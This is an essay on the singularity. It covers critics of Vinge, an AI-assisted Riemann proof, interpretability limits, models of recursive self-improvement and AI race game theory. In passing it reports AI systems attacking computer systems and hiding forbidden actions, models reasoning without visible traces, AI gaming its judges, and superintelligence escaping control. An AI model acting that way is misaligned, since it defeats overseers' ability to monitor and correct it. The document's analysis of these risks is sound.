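
Speed alone would not put a mind beyond our understanding. A human mind running a million times faster would be what Vinge called weakly superhuman, and we could still understand its thoughts if we had the time. A strongly superhuman mind would differ from ours in kind. Vinge asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of living as a dog would produce any human insight. We would stand to a strongly superhuman mind roughly as a dog or, in another of his comparisons, a goldfish stands to us.

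In 1998 Hanson collected comments on Vinge's idea from a group of writers and researchers. In his own reply, he argued that the goldfish comparison puts the important boundary in the wrong place. A goldfish cannot understand people because it cannot think abstractly, whereas humans have language, logic and a general theory of computation. A creature with those can learn, at least in outline, about minds unlike its own, even much more capable ones. Hanson expected the future to become gradually harder to predict the further ahead one looks, as it usually does, rather than impossible to predict past a certain point.

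Bostrom objected that unpredictability is a stronger claim than people realise. Anyone who believed that nothing could be known about the world after a singularity would have no reason to try to make it go well, because they could not know what any present action would lead to. He thought some predictions were possible. Competing superintelligences would probably obey some principles of economics, and a superintelligence with a known goal would tend to achieve it. If its makers had given it the sole aim of producing park benches, people could predict that it would produce a great many, though they might have no idea how. He admitted that a serious mistake could give the machine goals its makers never intended, and that knowing what they wanted would then be little help.

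Vinge conceded much in reply. He observed that audiences had usually doubted that anyone could build a human-equivalent machine, whereas these critics mostly attacked the claim that superhumans would be unknowable. He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He distinguished this strong claim from a milder one, that progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind from past progress and less knowable. He thought the milder claim "still very credible". His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he had come to find a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. On that view, the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person, but it would have extraordinarily good intuition, supplied by a vast organisation working below consciousness, much as people depend on mental processes they never notice.

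In *Singularity – Clarifying Timing Claims*, Robin Hanson (1998) said he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally. He thought their remaining disagreement was about time. Most thoughtful people would accept that their descendants might become very hard to envision over a billion years, but Vinge thought something similar could happen within a few years of the first superhuman machine. Hanson asked for an argument for why this would happen so quickly and did not think he had received one.

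Hanson and Bostrom made the better case. The strong claim also undermines the rest of the theory, because a person who knows nothing about superhuman minds cannot know that they would speed up progress or end the human era. The mild claim is harder to dismiss, and it may be enough to cause trouble. Someone playing chess against a modern program can predict with great confidence that she will lose, but she cannot predict the moves, and knowing the result does not help her avoid it. But she faces this opponent only because somebody built it, and Vinge's argument about unknowable minds gives no reason to think that anybody will build a superintelligence.

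### A proof and a network

Two events in late 2026 show how differently the limits of understanding can work in practice. The first was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI system, Claude, and released it on 20 November. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

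The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A person who read one line every five seconds, for eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need almost twelve years to read it. A version of 76,000 lines, which the same person could read in about thirteen working days, appeared on 25 November. Michael Rubinstein (November 2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that computer checks confirmed this version too.

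People can read a proof without understanding it, and line counts are a rough measure because Lean text spells out steps that a mathematician would skip. Still, the text shrank by a factor of more than 200 in five days, so its original length was evidently a poor guide to how complex the mathematics had to be. To accept the result, people had to trust the checking program and make sure that the statement it checked was the Riemann hypothesis, but they didn't have to follow 17 million lines. The argument from complexity leaves out this kind of growth in understanding through tools. However, a checker can establish that a theorem is true without giving anybody a sense of why.

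Neural networks, the systems behind modern AI, are a harder case because a training procedure sets their internal numbers and nobody writes down their rules. Researchers in a field called interpretability try to work out what those numbers do, but no program can certify that their explanations are complete.

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact, but this proved difficult. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had similarly shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Researchers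 can also learn a lot by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing any reasoning down.

Two leading teams have given up full explanation as their main goal, which is good evidence that it is hard. It is weaker evidence of a permanent limit, because Lindsey also gives urgency as a reason for the change. AI systems had already attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers needed to find out why.

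Other researchers were becoming more hopeful at the same time. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, even in models with trillions of adjustable numbers. The main example is InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network whose last layer had almost no neurons that were easy to interpret. Later networks of the same size, trained on the same data, had a better internal layout, and 99 to 100 percent of their last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. The designers had changed the layout only to help deep layers learn better, but the result showed that much of the apparent limit on human understanding was a fault in the earlier network.

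Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons chosen for their apparent meaning generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the job. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in a model.

Someone could understand every neuron and still not understand the network, just as an economist could know every word of a tax code and still not know how it would affect house prices. But these results do show that understanding is growing, partly because researchers have better tools and partly because they have changed the networks themselves. The second column of the table above is therefore not fixed at 92 years, though nobody knows which row applies to us.

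### Too limited to begin

The same limits could also prevent a singularity, if people are not clever enough to start one. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to something if its ways of forming concepts can never allow it to grasp that thing. Some things that a monkey can grasp are closed to a rat, and McGinn argued that the explanation of how brains produce consciousness is closed to humans. He was writing about consciousness, not building machines, so using his idea to argue against a singularity requires assuming that the principles of superhuman intelligence are also closed to us, and that people cannot build what they cannot explain.

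Walsh, a computer scientist, argues that humans may not be intelligent enough to set off a singularity. Believers sometimes say that human intelligence is a tipping point because only humans can design new intelligence. Walsh replies that this assumes what they need to prove, namely that humans have enough intelligence to start the process. In 2016 he expected superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years, but he thought that even a superhuman machine might not be intelligent enough to start a runaway increase in intelligence.

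The objection loses much of its force because engineers do not have to design an artificial mind part by part. They choose the general layout of a network, the data and a measure of success, and the training procedure then makes vast numbers of small adjustments that improve the score. This resembles the wheel experiment, but with billions of weights instead of four and an automatic procedure instead of the chain of students. Evolution also produced human intelligence without understanding anything, so there is little reason to believe that only a mind that understands intelligence can produce it.

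In 1998, Vinge proposed a test for whether a singularity was on its way. If programmers went on building large systems by conventional, deterministic software engineering, he would bet that complexity would make them fail. If the most powerful systems came instead from methods like those of biology, with some of the unpredictability of animals, a singularity was likely. He guessed that the answer might become clear in ten or fifteen years. In 2012, a trained neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and training has since become the standard way to build the most capable AI systems. This removes the obstacle that Vinge considered most likely, but it does not prove that a singularity is coming, because the test was only his intuition about which symptoms to watch for.

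The Riemann proof is more direct evidence. Mathematicians had failed to find one for 167 years, and an AI system whose makers could not fully explain its workings did much of the work. People can therefore build a machine that outdoes them at a very hard intellectual task without first understanding how it does so, which refutes the general claim that people cannot build what they cannot explain. The proof is not evidence against Walsh's doubt about a runaway, because finding a proof is different from making oneself steadily more intelligent.

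Human limits may still matter because training depends on measuring success. Training works well when something can score the results reliably, as Lean can with a proof and the clock could with the wheel. It has little to guide it where neither a person nor a program can tell a good answer from a slightly better one, as with advice on a fifty-year policy. AI might then improve quickly in mathematics and programming but much more slowly in fields where people are poor judges. It might also learn to produce answers that merely look good to its judges, and people who did not understand the system would struggle to notice.

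## Mathematical models of self-improving AI

A machine better than people at designing machines could probably improve on itself, but this might not lead to the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good thought would "unquestionably" follow. Each improvement might be smaller than the one before, and the total gain could then stay small even if the improvements never stopped.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into an argument with explicit premises. Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for a system more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for a system as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

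1. People will create AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. AI++ will therefore arrive within centuries.

Chalmers qualifies every line of his argument with "absent defeaters", meaning roughly that nothing gets in the way. He supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine people will eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The second premise holds if people reach AI by a method they can extend. A learning algorithm is probably extendible, but ordinary human reproduction is not.

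The third premise is Good's, and it depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that more intelligence always brings at least proportionately more ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. If the gain instead halves with each generation, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total increase never exceeds about 21 percent. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion, though he points out that the thesis only has to hold until AI++ is reached.

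Someone who doubts that intelligence is a single thing can make the same argument about a narrower ability, such as programming. The argument then needs the further premise that an explosion in programming ability would bring the abilities people care about, such as doing science or waging war.

The words "absent defeaters" mean that the conclusion claims only conditional inevitability. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build the machines. Chalmers thought that motivational defeaters, like that decision, were the most likely. When he discussed defeaters of this kind with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power would then be more likely to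 create it first.

### The growth equation

The proportionality thesis is hard to test because intelligence has no agreed unit. Economists have a similar equation for the growth of technology, however, and Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to AI. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research effort:

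rate of change of A = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up as research effort increases. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is lower, the rate less than doubles because some researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many artificial researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for E, and dividing by A to get a percentage growth rate, gives:

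growth rate of A = g × A^e, where e = λ − β

Here g is the growth rate at the start, when A is 1. The exponent e is the gain from more research effort minus the loss from ideas getting harder to find, and the outcome depends on its sign. Suppose g is 50 percent a year, compounded continuously.

| Years | e = 0.5 | e = 0 | e = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
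| 3 | 16 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 4 | infinite | 7.4 | 4.0 |

When e is 0.5, each improvement raises the growth rate, and A reaches infinity after 4 years. This is hyperbolic growth, and for any positive e, A reaches infinity after 1/(e × g) years. When e is zero, the two forces cancel out and A grows exponentially, to about 7.4 times its starting level in 4 years. When e is −0.5, A quadruples in 4 years and never stops growing, but its growth rate keeps falling.

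The three cases are hard to tell apart at first. After one year, A is 1.78, 1.65 or 1.56, and measurements of AI progress are rough enough that an observer might not know which case applies.

### Stopping short of infinity

No real machine can become infinitely capable. Ord (2026) is unsure whether anyone working on these models thinks one could, and notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even Kurzweil found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Growth might stop at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, possibly far below the limits of intelligence itself.

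The change can be large even if growth has a ceiling. Suppose e is 0.5 and growth stops abruptly when A reaches a thousand times its starting level. A reaches that level after about 3.87 years, less than seven weeks before the formula reaches infinity.

Ord also shows that infinity is harder to reach than the equation suggests. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in steps, and each step takes time. A finite number of finite steps adds up to a finite total, so A can reach infinity only if infinitely many steps fit into a finite period. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described such a process in 1985. If AIs that do research double the speed of computers in two years, they then run twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. After four years they have completed infinitely many doublings.

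For this to happen, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop, which Ord calls the generation time, must shrink towards zero. That seems very unlikely. A successor to today's most advanced chip-making equipment might take decades to develop, and a better way of training models takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but would soon run out of useful changes if the model itself stayed the same. If generation time has a minimum and each generation multiplies capability by the same factor, growth speeds up for a while, settles into a fast exponential and finally levels off.

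Even a tenfold speedup in research could be more than society could handle. Ord observes that if automation sped up research by that much and changed nothing else about the curve, each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Ideas get harder to find in most fields. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), estimated that research productivity in the United States halves about every 13 years. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), cites their estimate that research productivity for computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, which is a halving about every ten years.

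These figures are evidence that β is above zero, but not that e is below zero. Better chips did not produce more chip researchers, so companies had to hire them. In automated AI research, the AI systems being produced can also do the research. If research productivity halves each time A doubles, but the number of artificial researchers also doubles, A keeps growing at the same percentage rate.

In a 2025 article for the research group Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated the ratio of λ to β from the history of three subfields of AI research. A ratio above 1 means that e is positive. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the underlying figures to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so e is about 0.39. The uncertainty is large, and for two of the three subfields the 90 percent interval extends below 1, in one case to 0.38.

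Chan and colleagues then calculate how fast progress would accelerate. Software improvements currently double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. With e at 0.39, each doubling would take about 76 percent as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as at the start. If nothing intervened, efficiency would become infinite at about 19 months.

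The estimate of 0.39 is questionable. Computing power grew rapidly in the years Ho and Whitfill studied, so some of the progress they credit to software may have needed bigger computers, in which case the true e would be lower. Their data also leave out most improvements made after a model's initial training, so the true e could be higher. A λ of 1.40 is odd too, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas economists usually assume that the rate less than doubles.

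Another problem is that A combines two kinds of improvement. Under the standard equation, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research that a given computer can do on those tasks. An explosion needs both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks.

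Tadepalli estimates a return for each, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion to occur. The estimate for capability is 3.45, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 8.22. For efficiency it is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations that drew values from these ranges, an explosion occurred 49 percent of the time. It occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so the 49 percent mostly reflects uncertainty about that rate.

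*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) offers a rough calculation of whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability. It estimates that raising the index by one point through better algorithms alone takes an efficiency gain of about 15 percent, and that efficiency has historically risen about as fast as research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Speed-ups reported by AI engineers suggest that the actual gain has been around 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. By this estimate, the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, but the gain per point seems to be rising.

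### Bottlenecks

Most of these calculations assume that artificial researchers do not need ever larger computers. This may be false, because testing ideas in AI takes a great deal of computing power. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI spent only about 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments. If a company had a million artificial researchers but no more chips than before, the researchers might have to wait a very long time to run their experiments.

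How much a shortage of computing power would limit self-improving AI depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with two models and got opposite answers. In their baseline model, computing power and researchers are strong substitutes, so better planning can make up for a shortage of chips. Their other model assumes that experiments must grow along with the largest AI systems. In that model, computing power and researchers are strong complements, so extra researchers are nearly useless without extra chips.

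The dispute is therefore about whether small experiments reliably predict how large systems will perform. Researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs, and better extrapolation might reduce the need for large ones. But the benefits of some methods become clear only at scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, gives much larger gains in large training runs than in small ones, where its gains are fairly small. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed and think only more data could settle the question.

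More efficient algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, but they also let the company train a larger system with the same chips. If experiments have to grow along with that system, they end up needing as much computing power as before, so greater efficiency does not automatically solve the problem.

Training time is a separate constraint, since the longest runs take three months or more. If a new generation of AI takes three months of research and three months of training, infinitely fast researchers would only cut the total to three months. Companies can partly avoid the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, and more efficient training would shorten the run, but nobody knows how much time either method could save.

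A bottleneck might also restrict the explosion to certain abilities. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the results, but not at most other kinds of economically useful work. They also expect temporary spurts. For example, if code already runs at 50 percent of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed.

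Two co-authors added in a note for METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, that they did not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues against the claim that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. This is a stronger claim than any of these estimates support, and he thinks it should be uncontroversial that the claim is false.

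He also argues that sustained growth at such rates would be extraordinary, so believers need extraordinary evidence, and he finds that they offer only a few suggestive considerations. He cites world population as a warning. It grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that one well-known model predicted it would reach infinity in 2026, but then growth slowed. His demand for extraordinary evidence is fair when someone says that an explosion must happen. It has less force against someone who says that one might, or who expects a smaller one, such as a tenfold acceleration that lasts two years.

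Thorstad also argues that good ideas become scarcer because researchers find the easy ones first. The number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research in the United States fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He adds that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so artificial researchers would face it too. He is right, but the exponent β already represents this effect. The outcome depends on whether the number of researchers grows faster than good ideas become scarce, and his examples come from fields where discoveries did not produce more researchers.

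His argument from bottlenecks is harder to answer. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit and the rest not at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Tadepalli's model partly answers this, because in it the share of tasks that need people shrinks as AI improves. If only one task in a hundred can't be sped up, the process can become up to a hundred times faster. But this answer fails if any important task can never be sped up, and a training run that takes a fixed number of weeks might be such a task.

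Thorstad next objects that physical constraints will eventually stop any growth process. His main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. But an intelligence explosion driven by software would not need better chips, at least at first. Chalmers would add that it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the upper limit of intelligence.

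Finally, Thorstad argues that huge increases in computing power have produced only modest increases in intelligence. The number of transistors in the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, performance improved only linearly while computing power grew exponentially.

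Ord replies that whether progress is linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. If a program's rating rises linearly, its odds against that opponent rise exponentially. Neither scale is the true one, so the linear rise in ratings isn't evidence for either slow or fast growth. Chalmers similarly conceded in 2010 that his own argument would fail on some rescaled measures of intelligence. It is better to measure the effective workforce, because the growth equation depends on how much research the machines can do, whatever number one assigns to their intelligence.

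Some of what Thorstad said about AI is now out of date. He took the slowing of Moore's law as a sign that hardware progress would slow too, but companies have bought more chips, and by one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the total is growing about 3.3-fold a year. He also suggested that algorithms might already be close to the best achievable, but the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen about 700-fold by 2026.

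Thorstad also wrote that nobody had supplied a plausible measure of intelligence that showed consistent exponential growth. One candidate is now METR's measure of the length of software tasks that an AI system can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Tadepalli reports that this length has doubled every four to seven months. But Ord warns that it could in principle go to infinity if a system merely became perfectly reliable at a narrow range of tasks, so the measure only partly meets Thorstad's challenge.

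His points about bottlenecks and the burden of proof still hold, and they are enough to show that "unquestionably" is too strong. But they no longer justify treating an explosion as a remote possibility. It is hard to be confident in either outcome when the central estimates are close to the threshold and their ranges extend well to either side of it.

### Why the equations cannot prove necessity

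Better data would narrow these ranges but would not prove a forecast. Chalmers defended the proportionality thesis partly by pointing to Alan Turing. He thought Turing's design ability exceeded an average person's by a fairly small amount, yet Turing produced a computer, while the average person would have produced nothing of importance. Thorstad objected that this was a single observation from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. Even if it showed strong returns at that time, it could not show that they would last.

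Ord reaches the same conclusion mathematically. Whether growth runs away depends on the returns to research at every level of capability from today's upward, and nobody can measure returns at levels no machine has reached. An e of 0.39 today is evidence for an explosion, but e could fall below zero after the next two doublings. It could also start out negative and rise later. Tadepalli's simulations avoid this problem only by assuming that the key exponents stay constant as the technology advances.

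The growth equation also includes research effort, E, which people still control. Setting E proportional to A assumed that the artificial researchers keep running on all the available computers. If their owners switched them off, or a government forced the owners to do so, and no human researchers took over, E would be zero and A would stop growing, whatever the value of e.

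## Races between developers, in theory and in simulation

The owners of self-improving AI systems could switch them off, but they may not dare to if a rival would carry on. Vinge inferred from human competitiveness that somebody would always carry on. Game theory can test this inference because it shows when a government or company would build something even though it would prefer that nobody did.

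### Two games

Suppose two governments must each decide whether to build a superintelligence without knowing what the other will decide. The table shows how much one of them values each outcome, on an arbitrary scale.

| | Rival abstains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 10 | 2 |
| Abstain | 6 | 0 |

If the rival abstains, a government gets 10 by building and 6 by abstaining. If the rival builds, the government gets 2 by building and nothing by abstaining. Building is better in both cases, so both governments build and get 2 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had abstained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If it describes the real situation, Vinge was right, and a promise to abstain won't help because each side gains by breaking it.

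Now suppose that a superintelligence might escape control, and that this danger cuts the value of building alone from 10 to 5. A government that expects its rival to abstain does better by abstaining too, since 6 is more than 5. Joint restraint is now a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither side can gain by changing its own choice. But a race is also a Nash equilibrium, because 2 is still more than 0. In this game, known as a trust dilemma or stag hunt, both governments prefer joint restraint, but each will build if it expects the other to build.

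If a government thinks its rival will abstain with probability *p*, abstaining is worth 6*p* on average and building is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so abstaining is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. Two governments that were each 60 percent sure that the other would abstain would both build, even though both would prefer joint restraint.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the dangers of superintelligence make the race a trust dilemma, so cooperation is strategically sound as well as desirable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. By contrast, *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing language models, treats races for more capable AI as prisoner's dilemmas and only the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Nobody has measured the payoffs, so it is more useful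 to ask what they depend on.

### What turns one game into the other

Belief about the danger matters most. Suppose that a superintelligence is worth 10 to a lone builder if it works and 0 if it causes a disaster. Joint restraint is then stable when the chance of disaster exceeds 40 percent. If a government counts a disaster as −50 because it might kill everyone, a chance of about 7 percent is enough. Two governments that agree about the odds could therefore still have different incentives if they differ on how bad a disaster would be.

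Mutual restraint also requires both governments to be worried. A government that sees no danger will build regardless of what its rival does. Knowing this, even a frightened rival may build too, because abstaining would not protect it from a disaster that began in another country.

A government can also be wrong about its rival's intentions. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), only the US government so far appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. On this view, the race is avoidable, but American officials could goad China into it by assuming that it has already begun. The United States could then lose, provoke a war that might turn nuclear, or see the AI itself win.

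Verification can make restraint stable even if nobody fears the machine. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, suppose that inspectors would discover a secret project with probability *q*, early enough for the rival to build too. A cheat who is discovered gets 2 instead of 10, so cheating is worth 10 − 8*q* on average. That is less than the 6 from mutual restraint if *q* is above one half.

A government with a long lead may not care if its cheating is discovered too late for its rival to catch up. A long lead therefore makes cheating more attractive, though it also gives the leader more time for precautions.

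As the earlier example of twenty organisations showed, restraint gets harder as the number of capable actors grows. If each actor again has a 95 percent chance of abstaining, the chance that all of them abstain is about 86 percent for three actors and 60 percent for ten. The problem is worse in a trust dilemma, because the actors respond to these odds. Suppose that the payoffs are the same as before and that one builder is enough to start a race. To abstain, each actor then needs a better than two-thirds chance that all the others will abstain. That chance is about 90 percent with three actors, so restraint holds, but only about 63 percent with ten, so even an actor who wants joint restraint should build.

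### Racing to the precipice

Governments and companies that do race still have to decide how careful to be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model this decision in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

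A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If μ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race and a team gains little by cutting corners, but recklessness matters more when μ is small.

Armstrong and colleagues find the equilibrium when teams know nobody's capability (including their own), when each knows only its own, and when everyone's capability is public. With μ set to 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

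| Teams and enmity | Capabilities unknown | Own capability known | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk, and adding teams usually raises it. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when capabilities are unknown. When they are public, the runner-up can see how many precautions it must drop to overtake the leader, so the leader drops enough of its own that the runner-up would rather lose than take the extra risk.

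Suppose the leader is ahead by *d* and has safety level *s*. To overtake, the runner-up must lower its safety level to just under *s* − *d*, so winning is worth about *s* − *d* to it, while losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). These are equal when *s* = *d*/*e*, and the leader chooses this safety level, up to a maximum of 1. If *e* is 1 and the lead is 0.1, the leader wins with a safety level of only 0.1 and causes a disaster nine times out of ten. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe.

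This is consistent with the case for inspections, because inspections provide different information. Inspectors who confirm that nobody is building remove a reason to race, whereas two racers who learn that they are nearly level have a reason to take more risks.

Adding competitors can lower the risk. If μ is 4, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is about 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five. It falls because only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

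The model cannot show that a race is unavoidable, because it assumes that every team enters. It is more relevant to Vinge's remark that people could still influence how a singularity begins. How careful the leading team can be depends on the size of its lead and how much the teams dislike one another. Governments could reduce that dislike by building trust or merging projects.

### Competition as selection

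Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, has studied competition over much longer periods. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he defended a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops along a largely fixed course and shapes society more than society shapes it. He argued that "military economic competition" forces people to take up the options technology creates, in reply to the objection that technology only makes those options available.

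The mechanism is a kind of natural selection among societies. When a new technology appears, most groups can ignore it for a while. If one group adopts it and gains an advantage, the others eventually have to adopt it too or lose resources to that group. This can happen even if some people aren't competitive and nobody wants the final result. It can also happen without constant war, because governments imagine falling behind and adopt the technology before it happens.

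Dafoe's main example is Japan. The Tokugawa government brought the country's gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns, and in Dafoe's telling Japan lost the technology for about 200 years. It helped that Japan was an island and therefore hard to invade. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. After about 15 years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could from Western industry. Japan could choose its own path only until outsiders were strong enough to stop it.

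The mechanism works only where competition is strong enough that those who hold back lose out. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era and that the world now has more of a common culture, though he thinks warnings about falling behind an adversary still strongly influence domestic politics. The mechanism may also work slowly. If Japan could hold out for two centuries, selection is better evidence that a useful technology will spread eventually than that it will spread by 2040.

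Japan's restraint failed because the Western powers had never agreed to it. If an agreement included every state able to build a superintelligence, there would be no outside power to do what Perry did to Japan, at least until another state caught up. Selection also favours technologies that strengthen whoever adopts them, which an uncontrollable superintelligence might not do. But selection removes bad choices only after someone has made them, so it would not prevent someone from building such a superintelligence, and the first one could kill everyone.

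Critics object that calling a technology inevitable leaves citizens unable to imagine alternatives. Dafoe replies that people who want to change history need a realistic idea of where change is possible, or they will waste their effort where competition makes change hardest. This is fair, but it applies equally to people who overestimate the strength of competition, because they also misjudge where change is possible.

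### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivalry could also stop a project. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that rival powers deter one another from seeking superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that came close. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state might secretly corrupt a rival's training runs or physically attack its data centres.

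Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the plan by arguing that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They think states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could make these threats a stable deterrent. The original proposal included clear rules for escalation, data centres far from cities, and some openness about what happens inside them.

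In the prisoner's dilemma above, this could work. If sabotage leaves a lone builder with nothing, building is worth less than restraint once the chance of successful sabotage exceeds 40 percent. But the saboteur has to notice the project as well as wreck it. If it has a 60 percent chance of doing each, the chance of both is 36 percent, and building is still worth more than restraint.

Noticing a rival's progress may be the harder part. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that doing so reliably is more difficult than the proposal acknowledges. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but a better training method might run on the same computers in the same building as before. A government could therefore miss a breakthrough, or attack because it wrongly believed a rival had made one.

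*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), identifies a key assumption behind stopping AI projects by force, which is that others can detect some level of progress and halt it before smarter-than-human systems follow. If the last stage of development took weeks, as it might in an intelligence explosion, they would have little time to be sure of the evidence and act on it.

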